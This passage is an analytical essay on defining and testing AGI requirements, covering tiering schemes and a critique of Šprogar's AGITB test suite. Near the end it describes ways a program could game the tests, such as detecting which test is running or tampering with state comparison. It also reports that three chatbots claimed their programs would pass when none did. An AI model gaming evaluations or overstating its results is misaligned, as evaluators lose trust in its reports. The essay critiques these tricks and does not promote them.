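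Shapiro also noticed that people tend to stop counting a problem as AI once programs can solve it. James Slagle's SAINT, the first program to solve integrals at the level of a first-year calculus student, was an AI project. Once commercial software could do far more, many people stopped thinking of symbolic integration as AI. A requirement list will likewise lose abilities as systems master them if its author keeps only what current systems fail at. An ability that has become easy is still mandatory if the definition calls for it.

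### Mandatory and difficult are independent

Mankins didn't expect his difficulty scale to show which technologies were worth having. In Deep Tech Leaders' *Lab to Market Leadership with Chris Reichhelm*, a podcast, he describes a separate rating for how strategically important a technology is. AGI entries need the same separation. The placements below are illustrations, and all of them are open to argument:

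| | Known method in 2026 | No reliable method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory** | Broad factual knowledge | Learning a new trade on the job and retaining it |
| **Optional** | Grandmaster-level chess | Handwriting, with a robot hand and an ordinary pen, that passes for any given person's |

Broad knowledge is one of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, and language models get it from their training text. In Shapiro's article, the need for encyclopedic knowledge was a main reason to think that language was AI-complete. Broad knowledge has since become easier to achieve, but that does not make it less necessary. It may not be required under the working definition, though, because a system that starts out ignorant could still acquire it, given enough time and information.

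Learning a trade is in the right-hand column partly because of results like those in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), where both GPT-4 and GPT-5 get zero for storing new long-term memories. Handwriting is there on the assumption that no robot can yet imitate anyone's handwriting on request. If one can, the entry moves to the left-hand column but remains optional, since many intelligent people can't forge a signature. Research can move an entry between columns, but an entry changes rows only if the definition changes or there is a better argument about what the definition implies.

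### Out of reach for a design

A requirement can be out of reach for one design without being difficult in the sense above. Ships cross the Atlantic every day, but a car can't because it doesn't float. Anyone who claims that a design can't meet a requirement has to name the design, the property that causes the failure, and the steps that lead from that property to the failure. The argument should still hold after the system gets more training, a bigger network or better scaffolding.

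A language model with fixed weights can't by itself recall last week's conversation once the text has left its context window, and more training beforehand wouldn't change that. But if the scaffolding gives it a file of notes, anyone who still thinks the whole system can't remember has to explain what notes can't do.

Bakshi borrows a more ambitious argument from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compares a model trained on text to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to other words. Harnad thinks training on pictures as well doesn't help, because the model gets those as statistical encodings too. This argument does specify a design and a property. However, human eyes also turn light into coded signals, so the argument still needs an explanation of why a brain's signals connect it to the world and a camera's don't.

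Some arguments about an architecture's reach are mathematical proofs of what a transformer can compute, but most are informal, like Harnad's. Repeated failures don't show that an architecture can't meet a requirement, since models similar to BERT succeeded a year after BERT failed.

### Making "can learn" testable

"Can learn" is not a requirement until it specifies what the system must learn, how fast, how reliably and with what help. Otherwise it could mean learning anything at all, which a thermostat does when it adjusts to last week's settings, or learning everything, which no human can do. LSU's slides list similar elements for a requirement: who is responsible, what they shall do, how well, and under what constraints. NASA also lists words that can't be verified, including "flexible", "robust", "adequate" and "quickly", and several of them are common in writing about general intelligence.

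The right threshold depends on the purpose. British rules require car drivers to have a visual acuity of at least 6/12, meaning they can make out at 6 metres what a person with normal sight can at 12. Bus and lorry drivers need at least 6/7.5 in their better eye. For an AGI list, the definition of AGI sets the purpose, and human results on the same test can provide a comparison.

Suppose a list contains the entry "The system can learn a new job from experience". One possible rewrite is:

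> The system shall learn to decide claims under an insurance scheme that the examiners invented after its training ended. It gets a 40-page manual, 200 practice claims with the correct decisions, and ten working days. Thirty days later, without the manual or the practice claims, it shall decide at least 90 of 100 new claims correctly. It may consult two pages of its own notes, and no person may help it.

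The invented scheme prevents the system from relying on what it learned in training. The thirty-day gap without the material tests whether the system has retained the scheme, since it can no longer read the manual in its context window. Two pages of notes are about what a clerk might keep by her desk, and too little to copy the manual into. The entry doesn't mention weights, so a system whose weights never change could pass if it took very good notes. This follows NASA's advice to state what is needed and not how to provide it. NASA also wants only one thought in each requirement, so learning and retention would be better as separate entries, with an exam added on the tenth day to test learning. Otherwise a failure after thirty days could mean either that the system forgot the scheme or that it never understood it.

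The pass mark is a compromise between failing good systems and passing weaker ones. If it were 95, a system that is right 95% of the time would fail by bad luck almost two times in five. At 90, that system passes about 99 times in 100, but a system that is right only 90% of the time also passes more often than not. A longer exam would separate the two systems better. NASA suggests asking what would happen if a tolerance were doubled or tripled, and here the answer depends on the consequences of deciding a claim wrongly.

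The rewritten entry is also much narrower than the original. A developer could train a system on thousands of invented insurance schemes, which is roughly what Hofstadter feared would happen with pronouns. The examiners can make this harder by also keeping secret which trade they will test, so that the system might have to handle insurance claims one time and run a greenhouse the next. If it then failed at a trade that most people can learn from the same material, it would fail the requirement, like the driver with one serious fault, however many other trades it had learned.

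## Sorting requirements into tiers

Most authors sort the requirements on their list into tiers, or sort systems by how much of the list each one meets. Readers can infer from a tier only what its sorting rule justifies. They tend to go further and assume that the top tier is the most important and the most difficult, and that everything in it will arrive last and at the same time.

Authors use four main rules to define tiers. Two rank systems, by how well they perform or by how many required parts they have. The other two rank the requirements themselves, by how they relate to one another or by how big an advance each one still needs.

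### Degree of performance

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, rank systems by comparing them with people. They rate narrow systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing piecework online |
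| 1 Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4 Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

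A general system has to reach the percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The levels are nested, so an Expert system also meets the Competent standard. People can also use them to specify what they mean by AGI. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at Virtuoso and several older definitions at Competent. They place the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at Emerging. Robin Sloan's standard, which requires only that a model not be limited to a single purpose, would also fit at Emerging.

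A level does not show which tasks a system fails. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too, and they decline to give a number. They call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, but leave open whether a system must always pass the tasks that test this ability. If the pass mark were 95% and learning tasks made up 4% of the test, a system that could learn nothing new might fail all of them and still count as a Competent AGI, which would be absurd under the working definition.

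*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, learning and memory, takes a system's worst result in each family, and grants a level only if the system clears a threshold in every family, so strong results on some tests can't make up for a failure on others. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds in a similar scheme. To reach its second level, a system has to keep improving itself in at least one domain for seven days in a row. Thresholds like this make it easy to check whether a system has reached a level, but they need to be justified, since no definition of general intelligence implies seven days rather than six.

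The comparison group matters as much as the threshold. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they compare its English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A typical adult has no training in tax advice or radiology and does not speak Urdu, and would fall far short of the median skilled person on most tasks. Competent AGI therefore requires a wider range of skills than any individual has.

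In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare a system with a more ordinary group, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The comparison covers ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. They say that a system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, though still well below half.

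The level can also depend on who is using the system. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write good enough prompts.

### Number of parts

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* ignores performance and counts parts. A system's level, from 1 to 5, is the number of these that it has:

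- *Embodied sensory fusion*: one shared representation for at least two kinds of input, at least one of which the system acquires through its own actions.
- *Core directives*: lasting needs that make the system explore and set goals without an outside reward.
- *Dynamic schemata*: organised knowledge in which the system can revise one piece without full retraining.
- *A multi-expert architecture*: specialised parts that influence one another in both directions.
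- *An orchestration layer*: a controller that monitors the system's work and corrects it unprompted.

The paper applies the count to four kinds of system. Two of them, Soar and LIDA, are older designs for a whole mind. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, Soar sets up a subproblem, reasons about it and stores the result as a new rule. In LIDA, many small processes compete for a shared workspace, and the winners get deliberate attention.

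| Part | Leading language model | Robot model | Soar | LIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory fusion | No | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Core directives | No | No | No | Partial |
| Dynamic schemata | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-expert architecture | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestration layer | Partial | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Level** | 1 at most | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 |

So LIDA, which its developers have only partly built, outranks every leading language model. The paper acknowledges that the language models can do far more, but it doesn't rank systems by performance because a performance score mixes up what a system can learn with what it has already seen. An adult who fails an exam in a subject she has never studied isn't therefore unintelligent, and a model may pass an exam only because the answers were in its training text. The paper also argues that a definition based on performance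 gives engineers no guidance on what to build.

The complaint about exposure is fair, but examiners can deal with it without counting parts. They could give a Soar agent and a language model the same insurance scheme, invented for the test, and see which learns to decide claims. If Soar did better, the ranking would have some support. The paper reports no such trial, and its ratings are based on published descriptions of the systems. Someone would presumably have to teach Soar to read the manual first, though it might well retain the scheme better.

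The rating for language models also conflicts with the paper's own rules. Under these rules, a multi-expert architecture counts only in a system that also has sensory fusion or dynamic schemata, and an orchestration layer counts only alongside both schemata and experts. Language models get a "no" for sensory fusion and for schemata, so neither of their "partials" could become a valid point, and their level should be 0. If researchers proved that a language model has interacting experts, the model would have an invalid combination of parts and therefore no level.

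A level on this scale gives the number of parts a system has but often doesn't identify them. One Level 2 system might have sensory fusion and core directives while another has schemata and experts, leaving them with no parts in common. Level 4 is the first level at which the rules guarantee particular parts, because every permitted set of four includes schemata and experts. The paper warns that nothing can make up for missing sensory fusion, so a Level 4 system without it is not four-fifths of the way to true intelligence.

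### Dependence and level of description

The rule that an orchestration layer needs experts to orchestrate describes a dependence between two requirements. If one requirement depends on another, a system that fails the prerequisite fails both, and engineers should work on the prerequisite first.

Bakshi arranges his six main constraints as a ladder, which looks like the same kind of claim. He assigns each rung to a level of description, meaning roughly the science whose vocabulary it needs, and explains why the rung below doesn't supply it:

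| Rung, from the bottom | What it involves | Why the rung below isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol grounding | Connecting symbols to things in the world | – |
| Causal reasoning | Working out what an action would change, or what would have happened otherwise | A system could ground every symbol and know only which things occur together |
| Embodiment | Forming concepts and values through a body | A perfect causal reasoner may never have had a body |
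| Cultural transmission | Inheriting and extending earlier generations' knowledge | Someone with an ideal body could live outside any culture |
| Institutional intelligence | Taking part in rule-governed structures such as courts | People can pass on culture without formal institutions |
| Incentive compatibility | Dealing with others who have private information and different aims | Someone could master a court's procedures and misjudge what the parties want |

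These arguments show at most that a lower rung isn't sufficient for the next one, and some suggest that it isn't necessary either. Bakshi says that a system can reason about causes using ungrounded variables, and that incentive problems arise in markets where no institution is in charge. So an engineer can't conclude from the ladder that symbol grounding has to come first, or that a system without it will fail at everything higher up. Bakshi also says that his list doesn't describe how difficult each constraint is, so a higher rung isn't necessarily harder. Researchers can use the rungs to decide which discipline to consult.

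### Whether progress carries from one level to another

Bakshi argues more broadly that progress on one level doesn't carry over to the next, so no single architectural advance can produce AGI. He bases this on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1974 argument about the special sciences, such as psychology and economics.

Money illustrates Fodor's argument. It can be coins, banknotes or entries in a bank's computer, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A definition of money in the language of physics would be an endless list joined by "or", and physics has no laws about such a list. Economics therefore has laws that nobody can restate as laws of physics. Bakshi calls his own use of the argument an "analogical extension". He holds that his constraints also belong to different sciences, so nobody can restate one in another's terms, and he infers that solving one leaves the others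 unsolved.

Philosophers dispute the original argument. Fodor was extending Hilary Putnam's argument that if physically different things can have the same mental state, that state can't be identical to any one physical kind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early critics replied that the different cases might still share a physical property. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) argues that the failure of reductionism doesn't follow from Putnam's and Fodor's premises. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* holds that the evidence for widespread multiple realisation is much weaker than Fodor assumed.

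Even if Fodor was entirely right, Bakshi's conclusion doesn't follow. Fodor's argument is about whether one science can restate another's laws, but Bakshi needs a claim about whether one cause can produce two effects. Where people lack iodine, adding it to salt prevents swollen thyroid glands and also protects children's intellectual development, whether or not psychology reduces to anatomy. One training method could likewise produce two abilities. If anything, multiple realisation should make this easier, because many different settings of a network's weights might then produce each ability, and training has to find only one.

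Bakshi also makes a weaker version of the argument, that a complete explanation of one constraint still wouldn't explain another, and he thinks this version matters more in practice. It may be true, but developers often improve an ability without being able to explain it. They got language models to translate and write code largely by training on more text, without first working out a theory of either.

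Whether progress on one rung helps with another is an empirical question, and Bakshi offers some evidence. He cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, which found that further training by reinforcement (rewarding a model for good answers) brought large gains in the domain it covered and inconsistent ones elsewhere. This is a reason not to assume that all abilities improve together. He says that advances in language models have not produced advances in controlling bodies. But he also describes recent robot models, such as OpenVLA and pi-0, which developers build by taking a model trained on internet text and images and training it further on robot movements. He objects that such robots learn concepts in the wrong order, language first and body second. Even so, progress on one rung seems to have helped with another.

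He also makes five predictions and says what would disconfirm each:

| Prediction | What would disconfirm it |
|---|---|
| Progress on symbol grounding won't transfer to causal reasoning | Scores on the two have a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within twelve months |
| Cultural transmission and institutional intelligence vary together more closely than either does with causal reasoning | Across at least ten model comparisons, causal reasoning tracks cultural transmission as closely as institutional intelligence does |
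| No single architectural advance brings proportional gains on both bodily tasks and formal reasoning in one model generation | One release makes gains on both that are within a factor of two, with the same weights and no task-specific training |
| Training with incentive-compatible objectives makes systems coordinate better than others of the same size | A comparable model without such training does as well over at least five repeated evaluations |
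| No single innovation improves several constraints at once | One innovation brings significant gains on three constraints from at least two levels, in a published comparison with three or more older models that two independent groups have reviewed |

Bakshi deserves credit for giving thresholds, but they don't all test his thesis. The correlation in the first prediction could exceed 0.7 simply because the richest companies build models that are better at everything. Bakshi notices that shared training data could have a similar effect, and asks for model families that differ in the relevant way. A more direct test would be to train a model on grounding alone and see whether its causal reasoning improves.

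Bakshi's second prediction is awkward for him because he expects cultural transmission and institutional intelligence to vary together, even though he puts them on different rungs and says that progress on one does not affect the other. The fifth prediction is the fairest test. The transformer is an obvious candidate for the innovation, since it underlies today's language models and the robot models built on them, but someone would still have to make the comparison he describes.

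### Size of the advance

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort missing abilities into three tiers by how much new research each one needs. They cover the abilities on which GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, lost many points under the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-authored. Business-as-usual work is incremental research and engineering. A standard breakthrough is about as big as the step to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which worked through a problem at length before answering. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did.

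| Gap in GPT-5 | Size of advance | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about images | Business as usual | Newer models are improving rapidly |
| Predicting how physical objects behave | Business as usual | General progress tends to lift many abilities |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Business as usual | Models do much better when they get visual puzzles as text, so the trouble is probably in seeing them |
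| Hearing | Business as usual | A start-up, Sesame AI, already does better than the big companies, which give audio a low priority |
| Speed with images, sound and computer tools | Business as usual | Known methods steadily make models faster |
| Working memory for images and sound | Business as usual | Models already match people on text |
| Recalling facts without inventing them | Business as usual | Anthropic's models invent far fewer |
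| Storing new long-term memories | Standard breakthrough | Models can't learn lastingly after training, but researchers have ideas close to existing methods |

Nothing on their list needs a paradigm shift.

These reasons vary a lot in strength. The strongest are for hearing and factual recall, because someone else had already built a model that did better, so a known method existed. The case for on-the-spot reasoning is also quite good. When one engineer enlarged some puzzles without changing their logic, the models' results dropped sharply, as you would expect if the models had trouble seeing the puzzles.

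Physical prediction has the weakest reason for its tier. The best models were only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically possible, so there was hardly a trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott rely instead on the general tendency of models to improve at many things together, though they mention that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks this ability may need more fundamental advances. Bakshi says improvements don't spread this way, and neither side has shown that its rule holds for physical prediction.

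Their case that long-term memory needs no paradigm shift depends partly on remarks by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, suggested that a model might update its weights while reading its context. He is well placed to know what his researchers are trying, but he also has a commercial interest in their work.

This way of sorting is the only one of the four that bears directly on dates. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95% on the definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. All ten abilities count equally, so a model with no long-term memory could score at most 90%, and the forecast therefore assumes that the breakthrough happens. But the tiers go out of date quickly, because they describe the distance from GPT-5 in October 2025, and an entry that needed a breakthrough then might be routine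 work a year later. They also don't show which abilities are mandatory.

### A worked list

As an illustration, the list below sorts seven entries by their role in the working definition: the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information.

| Tier | Entry | Why the definition calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring skills | Solve unfamiliar problems | "Any domain" includes those that nobody prepared the system for |
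| | Learn from few examples | In some domains, such as rare diseases, only a few examples exist |
| | Keep what is learned for weeks | A system can't use a skill that it has already lost |
| 2. Using skills | Carry through work lasting days | Nobody can audit a large company in an hour |
| | Do so reliably | An auditor who is right now and then doesn't have the skill |
| 3. Particular domains | Perceive and predict physical scenes | Driving and building work depend on it |
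| | Control a body | Nursing and plumbing depend on it |

The definition sets no limits, so "few", "weeks" and "days" are choices. The requirement to learn from few examples depends most on such a choice. Someone who takes "enough information" to allow unlimited examples could drop it.

A system that fails a Tier 1 requirement has trouble in every domain where it needs a new skill. If it forgets everything within a week, it can't stay competent at processing insurance claims or running a greenhouse. Failing a Tier 2 requirement affects nearly as many domains, because the system may acquire a skill but be unable to do much with it. The two Tier 2 requirements are related but separate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will finish a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. Another system might rarely make mistakes but lose track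 of its purpose after a day.

A system that fails a Tier 3 requirement can't handle a class of domains, and whether that disqualifies it depends on how many gaps the definition allows. The case for making a requirement mandatory is weakest for controlling a body, since a person paralysed from the neck down is still generally intelligent. Blind people learn about their surroundings by touch and sound, which is a reason not to specify vision in the entry on physical scenes.

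Sorting the requirements by the size of the advance each needs would change the tiers considerably. Solving unfamiliar problems is in Tier 1 because general intelligence hardly makes sense without it. It would drop to the lowest tier because the nearest ability in Khoja and Hiscott's article is on-the-spot reasoning, which they expect ordinary engineering to finish. Predicting physical scenes, now in Tier 3, would join it there. Keeping what is learned would be the only one of the seven in the tier for standard breakthroughs. Learning from few examples, work lasting days and control of a body would have no tier yet, because Khoja and Hiscott don't assess them separately. Reliability could be only partly placed, based on their view of invented facts. This order would be more useful to a laboratory deciding where to put its researchers, and the original to an examiner deciding whether a failure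 rules a system out.

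## Pass-or-fail tests of necessary conditions

Ruling a system out for failing a requirement takes a test that settles whether it failed, and requirement lists rarely include one. Bieger and Thórisson (2018) complained in *Requirements for General Intelligence* that few proposals for evaluating AGI even list the minimum requirements carefully. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives twelve requirements and a test for each. He released the tests, which he calls the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB), as free software in April 2025 and has since revised the paper.

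### Predicting ten bits at a time

The system under test receives ten bits at each step. Each bit is a 0 or a 1 and represents the state of one signal channel, such as a pixel or a band of sound, but the system isn't told what the bits mean. It has to predict the next ten bits. It then sees the real ones, updates itself and predicts again.

A system has learned a sequence if, after a finite number of showings, it can reproduce the whole sequence by using its own predictions as the next inputs. Most tasks use seven-step sequences. If a system first reproduces one after three showings, its learning time is 21 steps.

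Šprogar chose this test because it is far removed from practical tasks such as those involving insurance claims or greenhouses. He agrees with Harnad that a test in ordinary language can't distinguish a system that understands words from one that has picked up statistical patterns in them. Random bits have no prior meaning, so a system gets little help from what it learned before the test. He also wants the test to stay close to how the brain's cortex works, which he describes as predicting streams of sensory signals. He assumes that high-level intelligence can emerge from this kind of processing, but he doesn't claim that a system that passes can reason or use language.

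### What the system has to do

The first three requirements concern the system's internal state:

- **Uninformed start.** Every copy begins in the same state and knows nothing about its environment. It may have whatever built-in biases it needs in order to learn.
- **Determinism.** The same state and the same input always lead to the same next state.
- **Permanent trace.** Every input changes the system for good, and it never returns to a state it was in before.

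Other requirements concern what the system does with its inputs. It must be sensitive to them and their order, cope with corrupted inputs, generalise from experience and keep responding in real time. It must also be able to learn a two-step pattern after a long history of other inputs. Another requirement comes from biology. A neuron can't fire again during its absolute refractory period, immediately after it has fired, so an allowed sequence never has the same bit on twice in a row.

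Šprogar calls the requirements behavioural, but the first three involve comparing internal states, so they are structural in the sense used here. The software has to compare two copies of the system and report whether they are in the same state, because an examiner can't check this by watching the predictions.

Permanent trace has a short formal statement. If A_t is the system's state after t inputs, then

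A_t ≠ A_s for all t ≠ s, with t, s > 0

Generalisation needs a way to give credit for predictions that are partly right. Šprogar defines a match score for two sequences α and β of the same length, which counts the bits on which they agree:

S(α, β) = Σ_j Σ_i 1{a_j[i] = b_j[i]}

Here a_j[i] is bit i at step j of α, and the term is 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 if they are not. An examiner could use this score to write a generalisation requirement as an inequality:

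E[S(χ*, χ)] > E[S(β, χ)]

In this illustration, χ is a sequence that the system hasn't seen, χ* is the system's prediction of it, β is the best guess by a program that has learned nothing, and E is the average over many trials.

The choice of β matters a great deal because a program can get well over half the bits right without learning anything. The refractory rule makes 1s scarce, so if the examiner picks seven-step sequences at random from all the allowed ones, a program that always answers 0 gets about 49 of the 70 bits right. No learner can beat that on average, because a 1 is never more likely than a 0. The new sequences therefore have to share some further pattern with the old ones, or there is nothing to generalise.

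### Five thousand trials without a mistake

Nine of the twelve tests use 5,000 randomised trials each, and the system must succeed in every trial. The other three run once. A system passes AGITB only if it passes all twelve tests. Šprogar uses this all-or-nothing scoring because specialised programs can meet any single requirement, so the difficulty lies in meeting them together, which an average score would not show.

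If failures are independent, a system that succeeds in 99.9% of trials has about a 0.7% chance (0.999^5000) of completing one 5,000-trial test without a failure. At 99.99%, the chance rises to about 61%, but the chance of passing all nine such tests is only about 1%. To have an even chance of passing all nine, the system could fail no more than about one trial in 65,000.

Šprogar wants to exclude luck and treats modest or inconsistent improvement as failure. This standard is reasonable for a requirement like determinism, which must always hold, so one exception in 5,000 trials is enough to show that it doesn't. The standard is much harder to defend for a skill like coping with corrupted input. A proofreader who restores 99.9% of garbled words is very good at this skill but would almost certainly fail the test.

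*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper on how unevenly AI abilities develop, argues that errors alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. This is a problem for any test in which one error means failure. Šprogar could answer most of this objection by still requiring a perfect score on the universal requirements but basing the pass mark for skills on how well people do the same task.

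### Attempts to pass

An early version of the paper describes a trial in which ChatGPT was prompted to act as two prediction models with six-bit inputs, and to print a code for each model's internal state along with its prediction. ChatGPT passed the first five tests and failed the sixth. When the input alternated between 111000 and 000000, it kept predicting that the last input would repeat.

That failure was strange, since a few lines of code can follow an alternation. The five passes don't mean much either. ChatGPT made up the strings it gave as "states" on request, so comparing them tested only whether its answers were consistent with each other.

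The revised paper gives Šprogar's expectations about language models instead of test results. He expects them to fail the uninformed start because developers train them before release. He also doubts that they can keep a permanent trace, because text eventually drops out of the context window. He expects hand-written programs to fail the uninformed start too, because their rules contain the programmer's assumptions.

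He also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write programs that would pass. They generated programs along with claims that these would work, but none did. Outsiders had cloned the software more than 200 times, but nobody had produced a verified solution, and Šprogar knew of no artificial system that met all twelve requirements. This is weak evidence of difficulty, because people clone software for many reasons and there is no count of how many seriously tried.

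### What would refute the hypothesis

Šprogar hypothesizes that any system with human-level general intelligence must satisfy at least these twelve requirements. He says that a demonstrably non-intelligent system that satisfied them all would refute the hypothesis, and by that rule it still stands.

But the rule is mistaken. A car with a full tank and a flat battery doesn't show that cars can run without fuel. There are four possible cases:

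| | Meets all twelve | Fails at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **Generally intelligent** | Consistent with the hypothesis | Refutes it: a requirement isn't necessary |
| **Not generally intelligent** | Shows that the twelve aren't sufficient | Consistent with the hypothesis |

The system Šprogar has in mind would belong in the bottom left. It would show that the requirements aren't sufficient for general intelligence, and he never said they were. It would not contradict the claim that they are necessary.

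*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a numerical criterion for intelligence and names two ways to refute it. A false positive would be a system that meets the criterion although nobody would call it intelligent, and a false negative would be a system that fails the criterion although everyone would call it intelligent. Either counts against a definition, because a definition is supposed to be both necessary and sufficient, but only a false negative counts against a list of necessary conditions.

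Šprogar's rule can be read charitably as a test of his other claim, that passing AGITB is a meaningful milestone on the way to AGI until someone finds a counterexample. An unintelligent system that passed would damage that claim, because it would show that people can reach the milestone without getting any closer to AGI. But whether the requirements are necessary is a separate question that needs a different kind of evidence.

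Evidence that could refute necessity is hard to get because it must come from a system that everyone accepts as generally intelligent, which at present means a person. In an early version of the paper, Šprogar said that humans consistently succeed where machines fail. In the revised version, he concedes that nobody can verify the requirements directly in humans, because we can't read off the state of a cortex and compare it with another. For most of the twelve requirements, then, the hypothesis is harder to refute than Šprogar suggests. The exceptions are requirements that we can assess by argument, and the necessity of two of these is doubtful.

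### A trace that lasts for ever

The permanent-trace requirement is that the system never returns to an earlier state. A memory of b bits has only 2^b possible states, so after that many inputs it must have repeated one, whatever program it runs. Taken literally, the requirement can be met only with unlimited memory, which no physical system has. If it were necessary for general intelligence, general intelligence would be impossible, even for people.

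AGITB checks only a finite number of steps, which makes the requirement very easy to meet. A program can add 1 to a counter every time an input arrives, though this doesn't help it learn anything. A 13-bit counter doesn't repeat for 8,192 steps, and a 64-bit counter running a billion steps a second would take more than 500 years to repeat.

The counter also shows that the formula does not capture the requirement as worded, which is that every *input* leaves a permanent trace. The formula requires only that the *states* of one system never repeat. A bare counter satisfies it without recording what the inputs were, so two copies with completely different histories of the same length would end up in the same state. Šprogar overlooks this when he cites the requirement to argue that different histories can never merge. He would need to add that condition to the formula.

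The system could easily pass a test of even the stronger version by writing every input to a file, since 5,000 ten-bit inputs take up about six kilobytes. A language model with a log on disk would also keep this kind of trace, even after the text had left its context window.

Šprogar says that human brains satisfy an effective version of the requirement, because each event causes tiny physical changes that nothing ever exactly reverses. That is probably true, but the working definition requires a trace that the system can use later, and physical change alone isn't enough. A brick left in the sun for a day also changes in ways that nothing exactly reverses. H.M.'s brain presumably changed with every conversation, though he couldn't remember having had one.

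### Starting without knowledge

Šprogar gives three reasons for the uninformed start. First, a system that can adapt to any environment shouldn't start with assumptions about a particular one. Second, he holds that brains have no innate understanding of their inputs and must build meaning through experience. He excludes inborn reflexes because they belong to older parts of the brain and don't amount to understanding. Third, a system that begins with its designer's knowledge may be handling symbols that only the designer understands.

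The first reason is mistaken because prior knowledge limits a learner only if the learner can't correct it. A doctor who moves from Oslo to Lagos brings some assumptions that are wrong there, but she is still better placed to learn tropical medicine than someone who knows nothing.

The second is a disputable theory of how human brains develop. Even if it is right, it describes only one route to general intelligence. The exact physical copy of a person discussed above would be generally intelligent and have a lifetime of knowledge from its first second. So a general intelligence need not start out ignorant.

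The third reason is the most serious because it rests on Harnad's argument about symbols, but AGITB already deals with it in another way. Its inputs are random bits that nobody has seen before, so a system that learns to predict them must have learned from the test itself. The examiner doesn't also need to require that the system knew nothing else.

Šprogar admits that adults fail this requirement too, and suggests that people may meet it only when the cortex begins to develop. That's a fair reply if the requirement concerns how a system became intelligent, but then language models should also be judged by their starting point. A developer can start every copy of an untrained network from the same random weights. Šprogar objects in an earlier version of the paper that random weights already contain some implicit structure, and that an outside procedure drives the learning. The first objection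 seems too strict, given that he allows built-in biases and that no two embryos have exactly the same wiring. The second is better, but it concerns whether the system can learn by itself, which would be a more plausible requirement than starting with a blank mind.

### Engineering around the tests

Šprogar publishes his tests in full and argues that they don't depend on secrecy. There are about 400 trillion seven-step sequences that repeat in a loop and obey the refractory rule, so a developer can't realistically store all the answers in advance.

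But the developer doesn't have to, because a program can record the stream once the test has started, notice when it begins to repeat, and play it back. Doing this for a seven-step sequence takes 70 bits of memory. The program would need further routines for corrupted inputs and the rest, and Šprogar expects the combination to be hard. But in an early version of his paper, he admits that an ordinary hand-written program might one day manage it, and anyone who tries to write one can read the tests first.

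He also describes cruder tricks. A program could work out which test is running by counting the copies that the software creates, then switch to a routine written for that test. It could also interfere with the procedure that compares states. Šprogar could make cheating harder by shuffling the tests, but he prefers to keep the software readable until somebody makes a credible attempt to cheat.

One alternative is to keep the task secret. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test. According to a forum thread on the proposal, *The Batch*, a human judge may design an experience lasting several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. The thread supports the idea but questions whether any task that people design can be novel enough to avoid known patterns. The task can't be wholly novel, but the judge only has to choose something that the developers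 didn't prepare for. The drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, whereas they can repeat AGITB in an afternoon.

### What a fail and a pass prove

Failing one of the tests shows that a system isn't generally intelligent only if the requirement is necessary and the test measures it properly. Permanent trace and the uninformed start aren't necessary. Skills such as coping with corrupted input are plausible requirements, but one mistake in 5,000 trials doesn't show that a system lacks the skill. The most damaging result would be repeated failure to learn simple patterns under any reasonable pass mark, because a system that can't learn them will struggle to acquire skills in any domain that depends on noticing regularities.

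A pass supports a narrow statistical claim. If a system succeeds in all 5,000 random trials, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.06% of the time on sequences of the same kind. It might do much worse on longer sequences, or on inputs much wider than ten bits, such as photographs with millions of pixels. Šprogar kept the sizes small partly so that the tests would run quickly, and partly because the first real AGI might fail bigger ones.

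A pass is also stronger evidence when the system wasn't designed to pass the test. If someone who had never heard of AGITB built a controller for a robot arm and it passed at the first attempt, the result couldn't be explained by tuning. It would be good evidence that the controller learns in a fairly general way from raw signals. It wouldn't establish general intelligence, because the controller would only have shown that it can predict short sequences of ten-bit inputs.

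## Scoring a system across many abilities

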